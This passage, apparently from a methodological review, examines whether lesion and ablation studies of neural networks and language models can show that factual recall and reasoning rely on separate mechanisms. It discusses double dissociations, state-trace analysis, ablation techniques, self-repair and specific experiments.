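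Ganis and Chater concede that one such network does not show that realistic distributed systems commonly behave this way. They chose two tasks that differ only in the value of λ, and recalling a birth date surely differs from checking a syllogism in more than one setting. They propose a partial test. Their network cannot draw a spiral and a loop at the same time, so if someone can do two dissociated tasks at once, a shared system with one setting is an unlikely explanation. The test is harder to apply to a language model because, although it may recall a date and subtract it from another within one answer, it writes the answer token by token and could change the setting between the two steps.

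### Extreme cases among random lesions

So far, each lesion has had an effect that someone could explain afterwards. Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, argue that some double dissociations need no explanation beyond chance. They trained a network to form the plurals of 2,280 English nouns and the past tenses of 946 verbs, including 26 irregular nouns such as "mouse" and 122 irregular verbs. All the words went through the same units and connections. They then lesioned 1,065 copies of one trained network, removing a random 3% of the connections from each, and scored each copy as a percentage of the intact network's performance.

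Scores on regular verbs and scores on irregular nouns each formed a lopsided bell curve. Most lesions did moderate harm to both. But a few left the irregular nouns nearly intact while badly impairing the regular verbs, and a few did the opposite. If someone published only the two most striking cases, readers would see a textbook double dissociation and couldn't tell that it came from the tails of a distribution. Juola and Plunkett compare this to a neurologist who examines every head injury in an emergency ward but writes up only the rare patients with interesting symptoms.

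Part of the spread in their scores probably comes from the small number of test items. The intact network got only 20 of the 26 irregular nouns right, so each noun changes the score by five percentage points. Suppose a typical lesion preserved 70% of these 20 nouns, and each noun was preserved or lost independently of the others. The standard deviation would then be about ten points, and roughly six of the 1,065 lesions would produce scores at least 30 points from the average by chance. Plunkett and Bandelow, who also lesioned a network with a single route for regular and irregular words, predict that chance double dissociations should be extremely rare but much more likely when the test has few items.

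Retesting the selected copies on new questions removes this kind of luck, because a gap that came from the choice of questions will shrink, while one that the lesion caused will persist. But a persistent gap does not mean that the removed connections belong together. They may be a scattered collection that happened to matter more for one group of words than for another. Juola and Plunkett note that damage could single out any group by chance, even "words with even parity", for which nobody would propose a module.

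Selection can also happen through how researchers define a good case. Guy Van Orden and colleagues, writing in 2001 about reading disorders, argued that neuropsychologists look for "pure" cases, patients with only one deficit, but never settle which other deficits should disqualify a patient. When a seemingly pure case turns out to have another deficit, researchers tighten the criteria and look again, and each new dissociation splits an old module into smaller ones. Van Orden and colleagues believed that this search assumes modules from the start and has no natural end. Their warning applies to ablation too. A researcher who compares recall of dates with recall of places, then European places with Asian ones, will eventually find a lesion that separates them.

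### Why larger networks behave differently

In *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, Bullinaria and Chater (1993) argued at least partly against Chater's earlier papers. They trained a network with 16 hidden units to copy strings of eight binary digits, except that it had to flip the last three digits when the first four were all 0 or all 1. Of the 256 possible strings, 224 follow the copying rule and 32 are exceptions.

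Removing one particular connection caused errors on 0.4% of the rule strings and 50% of the exceptions. Removing another caused errors on 41.5% of the rule strings and none of the exceptions. This is a strong double dissociation in a network that nobody divided into parts. But Bullinaria and Chater think it is an artefact of the network's small size, which lets one connection contribute so much to the output that it acts as a module without performing any identifiable function. When they weakened all the connections together, the network generally failed on the exceptions but still applied the rule.

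Bullinaria later explained why the double dissociations fade as networks grow. Each output unit adds up many small contributions, and its answer counts as correct if the total is far enough from zero, say beyond 2.2. During training, regular items reinforce one another and end up far beyond this threshold, while irregular items end up only a little beyond it. Removing half of the connections at random from a large network cuts every total by roughly half, because each contribution is tiny. A regular item with a total of 10 drops to 5 and stays correct, while an irregular item with a total of 4 drops to 2 and fails. Because random damage shrinks all totals by about the same proportion, the weaker items always fail first. This produces only a single dissociation, which is a resource artefact.

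A network has to be surprisingly large before this happens. In Bullinaria's simulations with 30 hidden units, many contributions were bigger than the total they fed into, because other contributions cancelled them out. With 100 hidden units, very few were. He estimates that modellers need tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units required to learn the task.

He also found an exception to his rule. When a large network was trained on the irregular items about 30 times as often as the regular ones, frequency roughly compensated for irregularity. Light damage then impaired mostly regular items and heavy damage mostly irregular ones, and the balance shifted at different rates depending on whether he removed units or connections. At carefully chosen levels of damage, this produced an absolute crossover. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist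 Networks*, observe that modellers have often assumed that different ways of damaging a network are equivalent, but this crossover depends on a difference between them.

Bullinaria points out that English naturally has this balance, because irregular words tend to disappear from a language or become regular unless people use them often. Recall and reasoning may well differ in the same way. A birth date follows no pattern, so a model can learn it only from repetition, whereas subtraction follows the same rule in every example. An experiment that compared famous birth dates with unusual subtractions would confound frequency with regularity, and either could produce a dissociation between "recall" and "reasoning" under general damage.

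### Models with billions of parameters

A double dissociation may be less likely to arise by accident in a language model than in a small network, because one weight among billions rarely decides an answer. Random damage should therefore mostly behave like the single dial. But a network is large or small only relative to what it has to learn. A language model stores an enormous number of facts, and its size does not guarantee that it stores any particular one redundantly. Researchers can check this for a given behaviour by measuring each component's contribution directly. For example, they could test whether any single head or MLP sublayer accounts for a large share of the margin in the sum that Nguyen and colleagues use for the choice between answering and abstaining.

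More importantly, people who ablate language models usually don't choose their targets at random. Ganis and Chater quote two conditions that Shallice set for a convincing counterexample from a distributed network. Each neuron must have only a small influence on the output before the lesion, and the experimenter must not pick the neurons by "some complex algorithm" determined by the dissociation at issue. Much ablation research deliberately breaks the second condition. For example, Gao and colleagues identified H-neurons by how well they predicted hallucinated answers. Searching millions of neurons for those most closely tied to one failure selects from the tails on a much larger scale than Juola and Plunkett did. The reply that double dissociations fade in large networks applies to diffuse, random damage, not to this kind of search.

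Random lesions in a large network have the opposite weakness, because they fail to reveal modules that do exist. Bullinaria and Chater imagine a network of 400 units, with one module of 100 units for long division and another of 100 for long multiplication. Removing 20 units at random would leave the division module intact only about 0.3% of the time. Nearly every lesion would damage both modules, so the experimenter would see no dissociation. Failing to find a double dissociation after random damage is therefore weak evidence against separate mechanisms.

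Removing specific units and then examining what the network's units detect seems more promising. Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005), in *Functional localization and double dissociations*, trained small networks to classify four kinds of logical argument, removed one hidden unit at a time, and analysed which input features each unit detected. In one network, removing unit H5 caused 96 errors on each of the two kinds of "if … then" argument and none on the other kinds. Removing H6 caused 192 errors on "not both … and" arguments and none on the other kinds. Judged by performance alone, H5 appears to handle "if … then" arguments and H6 "not both … and" arguments.

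The analysis of the units confirmed this for H6 but not for H5, which also responded to "not both … and". The network could evidently classify those arguments without H5. Medler and colleagues conclude that a double dissociation requires some specialisation inside the network, though what a unit does may not match the deficit caused by removing it. Their example supports the second claim well, but the first is too general, because the network that draws spirals and loops has no such specialisation and still produces a double dissociation.

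### State-trace analysis

To interpret most of these counterexamples, a researcher needs to know how many independent things the lesions changed. State-trace analysis is one way to find out. Donald Bamber set out the method in 1979, and John Dunn and Kim Kirsner applied the same reasoning to dissociations in 1988 and again in 2003. The researcher plots scores on one task against scores on the other, with one point for each condition, and looks at the shape the points make.

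Suppose that a single variable *z* determines both scores. It could be a resource, a setting such as λ or anything else that the lesions change. Suppose also that neither score reverses direction as *z* increases, so a score that rises with *z* can level off but cannot start to fall. The points must then lie on a monotone curve, meaning one that either never falls or never rises from left to right. The method doesn't require knowing what *z* is, how to measure it or what shape the two relationships have.

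Here are invented scores for an intact language model and three ablated copies, as percentages of questions answered correctly:

| Condition | Recall | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 90 | 80 |
| Lesion A | 60 | 80 |
| Lesion B | 90 | 50 |
| Lesion C | 70 | 60 |

In the first three rows, lesion A impairs recall and spares reasoning, and lesion B does the reverse, which is a clean double dissociation. This rules out a single resource that helps both tasks, because reasoning is better after lesion A and recall is better after lesion B.

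The double dissociation does not rule out a single variable *z* that helps recall and hurts reasoning. If the three conditions are ordered by *z*, with A lowest, the intact model in the middle and B highest, recall rises from 60 to 90 and stays there, while reasoning stays at 80 and then falls to 50. Neither score reverses direction, so one variable fits all three points. In this account, the intact model has the value of *z* that gives the best compromise, and the two lesions shift *z* in opposite directions, just as two lesions shifted λ. The idea is plausible because Hong and colleagues have reported a single direction inside language models that shifts them between reasoning and recalling from memory.

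With lesion C included, no monotone curve can pass through all four points. C scores lower than the intact model on both tasks, so any curve through those two points has to rise to the right. A scores lower than B on recall and higher on reasoning, so any curve through A and B has to fall to the right. At least two variables must therefore have changed across the four conditions, whatever they are and however they affect the scores. Dunn and Kirsner call this pattern a reversed association, because scores on the two tasks move together in one comparison and in opposite directions in another.

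The conclusion depends on lesion C, which an experimenter looking for dissociations would probably have discarded as the least interesting of the three. The conclusion also depends on the differences in scores being real. If C's true recall score were 90 and the drop to 70 were noise, C would fit on the same curve between the intact model and B. Researchers therefore need enough questions per condition to rule out any monotone curve that passes within the margin of error of all the points. Both tasks must also be free of floor and ceiling effects, which can hide a change in the underlying variable.

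Two variables still need not be two modules. In this example, C lowers each score by exactly 20 points, as general damage to the model would. The four points therefore fit a system with one shared mechanism, in which A and B change the balance between recall and reasoning and C weakens everything. The second variable would then be the general lesion effect that Teuber inferred from Lashley's rats. Two variables can also belong to a single component. A neuron's output depends on how strongly it responds and on how much input it needs to respond at all, and different lesions might change one or the other.

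If the points don't fit a monotone curve, they refute every theory with a single variable, but a good fit doesn't prove that such a theory is true. If the experimenter had tried only lesions A and B on a model with two entirely separate modules, one for recall and one for reasoning, the results would have matched the first three rows of the table exactly.

### Which inferences survive

An absolute crossover is still sound evidence against a single resource that helps both tasks. The counterexamples do not refute the proof of this, because each breaks one of its assumptions. For instance, the two lesions in the spiral network change a variable that helps one task and harms the other, and two random lesions of the same size may remove different connections that matter for different items. To apply the inference to a language model, a researcher should choose the ablations using one set of questions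 and measure the crossover on another.

Ruling out every explanation with one variable takes at least one more condition like lesion C. A third task that needs neither recall nor multi-step reasoning, such as copying a sentence, would help show that the extra variable is more than general damage. If lesion C left copying intact, it would be harder to argue that the lesion had simply made the model worse at everything.

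Showing that recall depends on a component more than reasoning does requires a comparison with other lesions of the same size. Suppose that ablating 50 selected neurons lowers recall by 30 points more than reasoning, while random sets of 50 neurons in the same layers never produce a gap of more than five points. Chance is then a poor explanation, but the selected neurons were the best of many candidates, so the fair comparison is with the best set that the same search finds with the task labels shuffled. This would give a real estimate of the number that Davies had to invent.

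Showing that a component is dedicated to one task takes still more evidence. The feedback wire in the flip-flop and the unit H5 both pass the behavioural test, and only examining the working system revealed that the obvious label for each was wrong. Neuropsychologists could rarely do this, but anyone with a model's weights can record what a component responds to and trace where its output goes.

Dissociations can also refute particular theories, as KF's did, if the theories are explicit enough to make predictions. Chater's example is patients who, like WB, can read familiar words but not invented ones, a pattern that some single-route networks have trouble producing. A claim that confabulation and logical error share one mechanism could be tested in the same way if its supporters specified the mechanism precisely enough for others to build it, damage it and compare the resulting errors with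 those of a real model.

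## Removing parts of a language model

To ablate part of a language model, a researcher picks a component, overwrites its output while the model runs, and measures how the answers change. A poor choice at any of these steps can produce a spurious dissociation or hide a real one.

### Five interventions

Let h be the vector that a component, such as an attention head, adds to the residual stream on a prompt x. The researcher replaces h with another vector and lets the later layers run as usual.

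| Intervention | New value | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | Deletes the component's whole contribution |
| Mean ablation | (h(x₁) + … + h(x_N)) / N | Keeps the average output over N reference prompts and deletes whatever is specific to x |
| Replacement from a contrasting prompt | h(x′) | Substitutes the component's output on another prompt, x′ |
| Scaling | αh | Weakens the contribution if α is between 0 and 1, amplifies it if α is above 1 |
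| Projecting out a direction | h − r rᵀh | Deletes the part of h that lies along the unit vector r |

Replacement is most informative when x′ differs from x in only one respect. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) builds such pairs from logic problems. In both prompts, the model has to evaluate "not A or not B". In the first, A is true and B is false, so the answer is true. In the second, A and B are both true, so the answer is false. Swapping a component's output between the two prompts shows how much of the information about B passes through that component. If x′ is an unrelated text, the method is called resample ablation.

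For example, if h = (3, 4) and r = (1, 0), then rᵀh = 3 and projection gives the new vector (0, 4). If r were one of the directions that Ferrando and colleagues linked to recognising an entity, projection would delete that signal and leave the components at right angles to r unchanged. The experimenter usually has to repeat the projection at every layer, because a later layer may write the same signal back into the stream.

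Accuracy is a coarse measure of an ablation's effect. Most researchers also record logits, the raw scores that the model assigns to possible next tokens before it converts them to probabilities. If ablating a component cuts the correct answer's lead over a wrong one from 3 logits to 0.5, the model still answers correctly, but the component clearly mattered.

### Attribution patching

Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads and about 459,000 MLP neurons, so ablating each of them separately on hundreds of prompts would take a very long time. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. If M is the quantity of interest, say the lead of the correct answer, then replacing h(x) with h(x′) changes it by roughly

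change in M ≈ (h(x′) − h(x)) · ∇M

The gradient ∇M, measured on the prompt x, is the rate at which M changes with each entry of h. If the replacement would change h by (0.5, −1) and the gradient is (2, 0.4), the estimated change in M is (0.5 × 2) + (−1 × 0.4) = 0.6. Computing this estimate for every component in the model takes one run on each prompt and one backward pass, the calculation also used in training.

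Attribution patching extends a local slope in a straight line, so its estimate fails where the model's response is nonlinear. Suppose a component determines where a later head attends, and this head already gives 99.9% of its attention to one token. A slight change to the component has almost no effect, so the estimate is close to zero, but fully replacing the component might redirect the head completely. Attribution patching is therefore a way to choose a shortlist of components to test by real ablation. Those tests reveal false positives, but to find components that the estimate missed, the researcher also has to ablate a sample of the rejected ones.

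### A patient who can be restored

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) observes that a neural network is almost the reverse of most systems in which people look for causes. Researchers know its full structure, including every parameter, can read every activation, and can intervene as often as they like. But the parameters have no obvious meaning, and nobody is sure what size of part to study.

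A stroke damages a brain once, and usually nobody tested that brain beforehand. A researcher can lesion a model, restore it exactly and lesion it somewhere else, thousands of times. Comparing lesions within one model therefore doesn't require universality, the assumption that all patients started with the same arrangement of components. Researchers still need that assumption to generalise from one model to another.

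Subtractivity, the assumption that damage adds nothing, is less secure. An ablation creates no new components, and the model cannot relearn anything because its weights stay fixed. But the ablation changes the input to later layers, so their contributions change too, sometimes in ways that make up for the loss, which can make an important component look dispensable.

### Self-repair

Researchers call this compensation self-repair. To measure it, Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, compare two changes:

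self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the component's direct effect

The direct effect is what the component adds to that logit, excluding its influence on later components. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, changes elsewhere in the model have made up the other 0.3.

McGrath and colleagues measured how much later layers compensate for an ablated layer in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that require a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. For layers in the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. In one example, ablating layer 18 made the attention heads in layer 20 contribute much more. Late MLP layers, which normally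 lower the score of the leading token, also lowered it less.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair after removing single attention heads, in several model families and on ordinary text. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it overshot, so that the correct token scored higher without the head. They attribute perhaps 30% of the repair to normalisation. The model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before computing the logits. Removing a large contribution often shrinks the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions end up larger.

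Another part comes from neurons that partly cancel a head's contribution. Suppose a head adds 1 logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the total falls by 0.3 rather than 1.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this kind of standing opposition explains self-repair in general. They had four models judge statements true or false and found that one or two neurons in each carried just over half of the signal for the verdict. They then varied that signal in steps and measured 81 later components. The contributions of 68 changed roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those 68 opposed it. If they are right, the lesion switches nothing on, so subtractivity holds in the strict sense. The near-normal score is still misleading, as it can be when a patient has found a workaround.

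This evidence comes from a single task with a one-word answer, and Ahmad and colleagues concede that other components might become active only after an ablation. Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation, and their view still seems safer.

The amount of repair also depends on the model's size. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". They ablated the heads that retrieve the name, removing a direct contribution of 0.5 logits from each of several models of different sizes. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, recovered slightly more than it lost. The largest, with 12 billion, was still missing about 0.38 logits. Much of the difference comes from heads that suppress whichever name the model is about to output.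 These heads subtract about 1.1 logits in the small model and only 0.2 in the large one, so the large model can recover less by reducing this suppression.

The 12-billion-parameter model thus repaired about a quarter of the damage, compared with 70% in Chinchilla. But McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers and tested facts stored in the weights, whereas this task involves copying a name from the prompt. Repair may well differ between recall and reasoning too, which could produce a false dissociation, as the injured hand did in Chater's example. If both tasks relied on a head but later layers could replace its contribution only in recall, ablating the head would impair only reasoning.

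Measuring the direct effect on both tasks would help expose such a case. Removing the backups would also help, but they are hard to find by ordinary ablation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks the heads of GPT-2 small, an early model, by how much each matters for supplying the right name. Eight heads are known to back up the three main ones. In the intact model, a backup outranked another head about 60% of the time, little better than chance. This rose to 94% when heads were ranked instead by how much their importance grew after the main heads were removed.

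### Activations never seen in training

Ablation can also produce combinations of activations that no input would produce. The model was not trained on these states, so some of the resulting errors may come from the unfamiliar state rather than the missing information. Rushing and Nanda examined one head in a small model, on the tokens where it had the most influence. Zero ablation shrank the residual stream on every one of these tokens, mean ablation on 98.75% and resample ablation on 90.66%. Zero-ablating another head sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation factor fixed.

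Ahmad and colleagues add that the standard ablations are really doses of different sizes. They compare a component's activation on a statement with its activation on a partner statement of the opposite truth value. If m is the midpoint of the two activations and D is the partner's value minus the statement's own, setting the component to a value v delivers the dose

d = 2(m − v) / D

A dose of 1 leaves the component as it was, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 swaps the two. Take an invented neuron with an activation of 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones:

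| Ablation | Value | Dose on a true statement | Dose on a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Mean | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Resample, from a true statement | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Resample, from a false statement | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Zero ablation pushes this neuron past its usual value for "false", whatever the statement, rather than removing its signal. The model should then misjudge true statements and do as well as before on false ones. An experimenter might report that the neuron helps the model recognize truths but not reject falsehoods, when the ablation has only biased the model toward answering "false".

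Mean ablation can give an extreme dose when the two activations in a pair are close together, because D is then small. This can happen even with the reference set used here, which makes mean ablation look harmless because it contains as many true statements as false ones. In the data of Ahmad and colleagues, the dose reached a size of 5.1.

### Controls

A control lesion of randomly chosen components should match the target lesion in both number and layer, because a lesion's effect depends on its depth. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* that lesions in the last 30% of a model's layers had almost no effect on its language. If a researcher compared selected early heads with heads drawn from the whole model, the random set would include many late heads whose removal does little, and the selected heads would seem unusually important merely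 because they were early.

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compares the effect of removing heads sensitive to an argument's content, or heads sensitive to its abstract form, with the effect of removing an equal number of other heads chosen at random. It uses only five random draws for each comparison. Even if the selected heads were no different from the rest, there would be a one-in-six chance that removing them did more damage than removing any of the five random sets.

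A stricter control removes components that a similar procedure selected for a different role. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) removes attention heads cumulatively from several models. In Qwen3-4B-Base, starting with the heads that combine information reduced accuracy faster than starting with random heads or with heads that mostly preserve information.

Researchers need to select components on one set of items and test them on another, because random lesions can produce extreme results by chance, as Juola and Plunkett found. Gupta and colleagues chose their attention heads on 1,000 prompts and measured repair on another 2,000.

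A researcher can damage the model in steps, by lowering α or by removing 8, 16, then 32 heads, to see whether an effect grows steadily or appears only at one convenient level of damage. Each step also adds a point to a state-trace plot.

A result should hold under different ablation methods. If zero ablation of a head ruins reasoning but mean ablation and replacement leave reasoning intact, the head's average output probably matters more than any information it carries about the problem. Agreement between methods does not prove the result, because all of them can trigger the same self-repair.

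### Heads for propositional logic

Chen and colleagues used several of these controls. Each of their problems gives the truth values of some letters, and the model must judge whether an expression such as "A and B" is true without writing out its reasoning. The problems cover 11 rules of logic and take one or two steps. The researchers ranked attention heads by how much mean ablation reduced support for the correct answer, and sorted the top-ranked heads into three roles. Splitting heads mark the boundaries between clauses, transmission heads gather information at the end of a clause, and fact-retrieval heads look up the stated truth values.

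On held-out prompts, Chen and colleagues removed the top 8, 16, 32 or 64 heads for each role and compared the damage with that from removing random heads outside the selected pool. Removing the top heads did far more harm in both Qwen3 models. With the facts placed first in the prompt, removing 64 fact-retrieval heads from Qwen3-14B lowered the probability of the correct answer relative to the wrong one by 0.74, while removing 64 random heads raised it by 0.04.

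Removing only eight selected heads from Mistral-7B cut its accuracy from 99.4% to below 50%, but removing random heads also did severe damage. Without the random control, Mistral would have looked like the most convincing case. Llama 3.1 8B started at 60.2% on questions with two possible answers and fell to about 55% however many heads Chen and colleagues removed. Because it started only about 10 points above chance, its result provides almost no evidence about the three roles.

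The random control also makes the Qwen3 result look slightly stronger than it should. The selected pool contains the heads whose removal did the most harm in the initial search, so the heads outside it are disproportionately harmless. A search with shuffled labels would be a fairer comparison and might narrow the gap, but a gap as large as 0.78 would probably not disappear.

Even so, the experiment cannot show a dissociation, because it includes only one task. The same heads might be just as necessary for recalling a birth date. The fact-retrieval heads look up facts in the prompt, so their role is not evidence about how the models recall facts stored in their weights. Chen and colleagues also analyzed only problems that each model answered correctly in both the original and the altered version. They therefore identified heads that correct reasoning depends on, which may not be the heads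 that cause logical errors.

### Lesions scored as aphasia

Roll and colleagues drew more directly on clinical work on aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage with symptoms ranging from dropped grammatical endings to invented words. They damaged one weight matrix in one layer at a time in five models of about a billion parameters each, from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. Four of the seven kinds of matrix belong to attention and three to the MLP. For each matrix, they set 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the weights to zero. This produced 2,528 lesions and 112,426 responses, which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored for 21 symptoms.

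MLP lesions produced at least one symptom in 59.4% of responses, and attention lesions did so in 56.8%. The mix of symptoms differed somewhat, with MLP lesions leading to more vague, formulaic and off-topic text and attention lesions to relatively more problems with fluency and the sounds of words. The distance between the two sets of symptom rates, treated as points in space, was 3.7 percentage points, or 8.1 when the lesion removed a whole matrix.

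These differences are small, and the two impairments are broadly similar. In Shallice's terms, the differences are at best a trend dissociation, the weakest kind. They are probably real, because they recurred in all five models and remained when Roll and colleagues replaced weights with their mean instead of zero. But the test measures disordered language, not invented facts or invalid inferences.

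The lesioned models' errors did not much resemble patients' errors either. On the same scale, unclear meaning appeared in 45.2% of 6,000 human texts, most of them from people with aphasia, but in only 14.4% of the models' responses. Repetitive loops appeared in 10.9% of the human texts and 43.4% of the models' responses. The experimenters always took the model's most likely next token, which encourages loops, so this procedure may explain part of the difference in loops.

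Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, are more optimistic about the comparison with patients. They gave a damaged 13-billion-parameter model the same picture-naming and sentence-completion tests as stroke patients. They then used a formula fitted to the patients to predict from the model's errors where a human lesion would be. In about two thirds of the conditions, the prediction was better than chance at matching the real lesions of the five patients whose errors were most like the model's.

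That match is weaker evidence than it sounds. The formula predicts lesions from errors, and the comparison patients were chosen because they made those errors, so made-up error scores might produce about as good a match. The test mainly confirms that errors predict lesions in people.

In a 7-billion-parameter model, Roll and colleagues detected no symptoms after ablating any single layer's matrix, and symptoms returned only when they damaged several layers together. This may be compatible with the finding that larger models repair less, because Gupta and colleagues removed enough heads from each model to cause the same direct loss. A single matrix is a smaller share of a larger model, so removing it may cause little loss to begin with. Comparing lesions by the number of parts removed can therefore give the opposite answer to comparing them by the contribution lost, and an experiment on recall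 and reasoning should report both.

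## Experiments that separate factual recall from reasoning

Several research groups have damaged or adjusted language models and then compared recall with reasoning. The most careful of these experiments found a single dissociation, in which factual recall got worse but logic did not. Arithmetic also got worse, so the experiment did not cleanly separate recall from reasoning. The only experiment to claim a double dissociation between the two is much too small to establish one. These experiments all measure how often models answer correctly, so they study the models' capacities rather than their failures.

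### An edit that damages recall and spares logic

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to stop models from reciting their training data. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* starts from the loss, the penalty a model incurs in training when it gives a low probability to the actual next token. Nudging the weights raises the loss sharply in some directions and barely changes it in others, and curvature measures this sharpness.

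A memorised passage depends on very particular weights, so the loss on that passage has high curvature in some direction. This direction differs for each memorised passage, so when the loss is averaged over millions of tokens, these directions look almost flat, while directions that many inputs share keep their curvature. Deleting the flat directions should therefore remove memorised text and leave general skills intact.

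To find the flat directions, Merullo and colleagues ran about 20 million tokens through the model. For each weight matrix W, they recorded the inputs and the gradients at the output. The inputs give a set of typical directions v_j, each with a size μ_j, and the gradients give another set u_i with sizes λ_i. (These are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of two covariance matrices.) The matrix is then a sum of simple terms:

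W = Σ C_ij u_i v_jᵀ, where C_ij = u_iᵀ W v_j

The estimated curvature of each term is λ_i × μ_j. The edit keeps the terms with the highest curvature until they make up 60% of the total curvature, and sets the rest to zero. For example, if the λs were 3 and 1 and the μs were 4 and 1, the four curvatures would be 12, 4, 3 and 1. The largest is 60% of the total, so the edit would set the other three terms to zero.

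They applied this to two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25 of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 32 layers. The intact model completed 99.9% of a set of memorised training passages word for word, and the edited model completed 3.4%. They then gave both versions a wide range of tests. The edited model's scores were 95–106% of the intact model's on logical reasoning and 93–99% on open-book questions, which come with a source text. Its scores were 74–86% of the intact model's on closed-book questions, which the model has to answer from memory, and 66–74% on mathematics.

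Some of the individual scores are more informative than the ranges:

| Test | Intact | Edited | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions, from memory) | 78.0% | 64.8% | 83% |
| TriviaQA with the relevant Wikipedia page | 76.0% | 72.0% | 95% |
| PopQA (facts about named entities, from memory) | 80.7% | 59.8% | 74% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 66% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 40% |
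| Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 106% |
| Logical deduction about five objects | 40.4% | 40.4% | 100% |
| Formal fallacies | 54.0% | 52.0% | 96% |

In the two TriviaQA rows, the edited model lost 13 points when it had to answer from memory and only 4 when the answer was in the text it was given. It could evidently still understand trivia questions and write answers, so it must have lost something more specific to retrieving facts from its weights.

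The evidence that logic survived the edit is also fairly convincing, though not on every test. Formal fallacies questions have two possible answers, and the intact model scored barely above chance, so its score had little room to fall. On the test with five objects, guessing would be right 20% of the time, and the model scored 40.4% both before and after the edit.

General damage doesn't explain the pattern either. Merullo and colleagues compared their curvature edit with Balanced Subnet, an existing method that learns which weights to switch off so that a model forgets chosen passages. The two edits raised perplexity, a measure of error in predicting ordinary text, by similar amounts, from 19.0 in the intact model to 22.8 after the curvature edit and 23.6 after Balanced Subnet. But after Balanced Subnet, the model kept 98% of its TriviaQA score and 90% of its GSM8K score.

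This is a single dissociation, and like KF's it refutes one kind of theory. If logic needed every component that recall needs, to the same degree, it should have declined too. The result could still be a resource artefact, and ruling that out would require finding an edit that damages logic but spares recall.

Balanced Subnet comes closest. It left the model better at TriviaQA than the curvature edit did (76.6% against 64.8%) and slightly worse on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 difficult tasks (46.3% against 47.5%), which is formally an absolute crossover. But more than the whole gap on BIG-Bench Hard comes from three tasks that do little to test logic: sorting words alphabetically, ordering adjectives and judging whether sentences about sport are plausible.

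### Why arithmetic fails along with recall

In one of the GSM8K problems, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The task is to find the total. The intact model works out that Charleston has 80 and Toulouse has 160, writes the sum 20 + 80 + 160, and answers 260. The edited model writes exactly the same steps, including the sum, but answers 220.

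This is the same kind of mistake as subtracting 1797 from 1817 and getting 30. Not all of the edited model's answers follow the original so closely, so the example doesn't show how much of the decline on GSM8K comes from miscalculation alone. But other scores also suggest a problem with calculation. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, mathematics fell from 23.4% to 15.8% while computer science stayed at 26%.

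The apparent improvement on Boolean expressions deserves less weight. Merullo and colleagues illustrate it with the expression "False or not (True) and False", which is false. By the usual rules, the model should evaluate the "and" before the "or". Both the intact and edited models instead split the expression at the "and" and wrongly evaluate "False or not (True)" as true. The intact model then swaps "and" for "or" when it recombines the halves, and answers true. The edited model keeps the "and" and answers false, which is correct despite the two earlier mistakes. The overall gain was 12 questions out of 250, and because each question has only two possible answers, some of those could easily be luck.

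Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations for why arithmetic behaves like recall. A model of this size may have memorised many sums as if they were facts, or it may calculate properly but rely on narrow, precise directions that other tasks seldom use. They admit they can only speculate about which is right.

Their results on different kinds of fact suggest a more general explanation. Accuracy on common relations, such as a country and its largest city, changed by a few points at most. The rarest relations, such as a company and its chief executive, lost 78% of their accuracy. This is expected, because the edit removes weights that few inputs use. It may therefore separate widely used weights from rarely used ones, rather than recall from reasoning. "Not" and "and" work the same way in every problem, while 20 + 80 + 160 and the name of a particular executive seldom come up. Bullinaria's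 warning about confounding frequency with regularity applies here. A fairer test would compare common facts with unusual forms of argument.

The damage to recall also depends on the form of the test. History questions on MMLU-Pro surely require knowledge, but the edited model kept 95% of its score on them, and its psychology score rose by a point. Those questions list the possible answers, whereas TriviaQA and PopQA require the model to produce one. Recognising the right answer may depend less on whatever the edit removed. If so, even the single dissociation partly reflects differences in difficulty between the tests.

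### A double dissociation from 60 prompts

In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) report the reverse lesion that Merullo and colleagues lack. They gave the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 30 recall prompts and 30 reasoning prompts and recorded its activations at the last token of each. If the activity of a layer, head or neuron differed reliably between the two sets, they classed it as specialised for one or the other. They then disabled each group of components in turn:

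| Components disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning | −3% | −14% |
| Random, equal in number | −2% | −2% |

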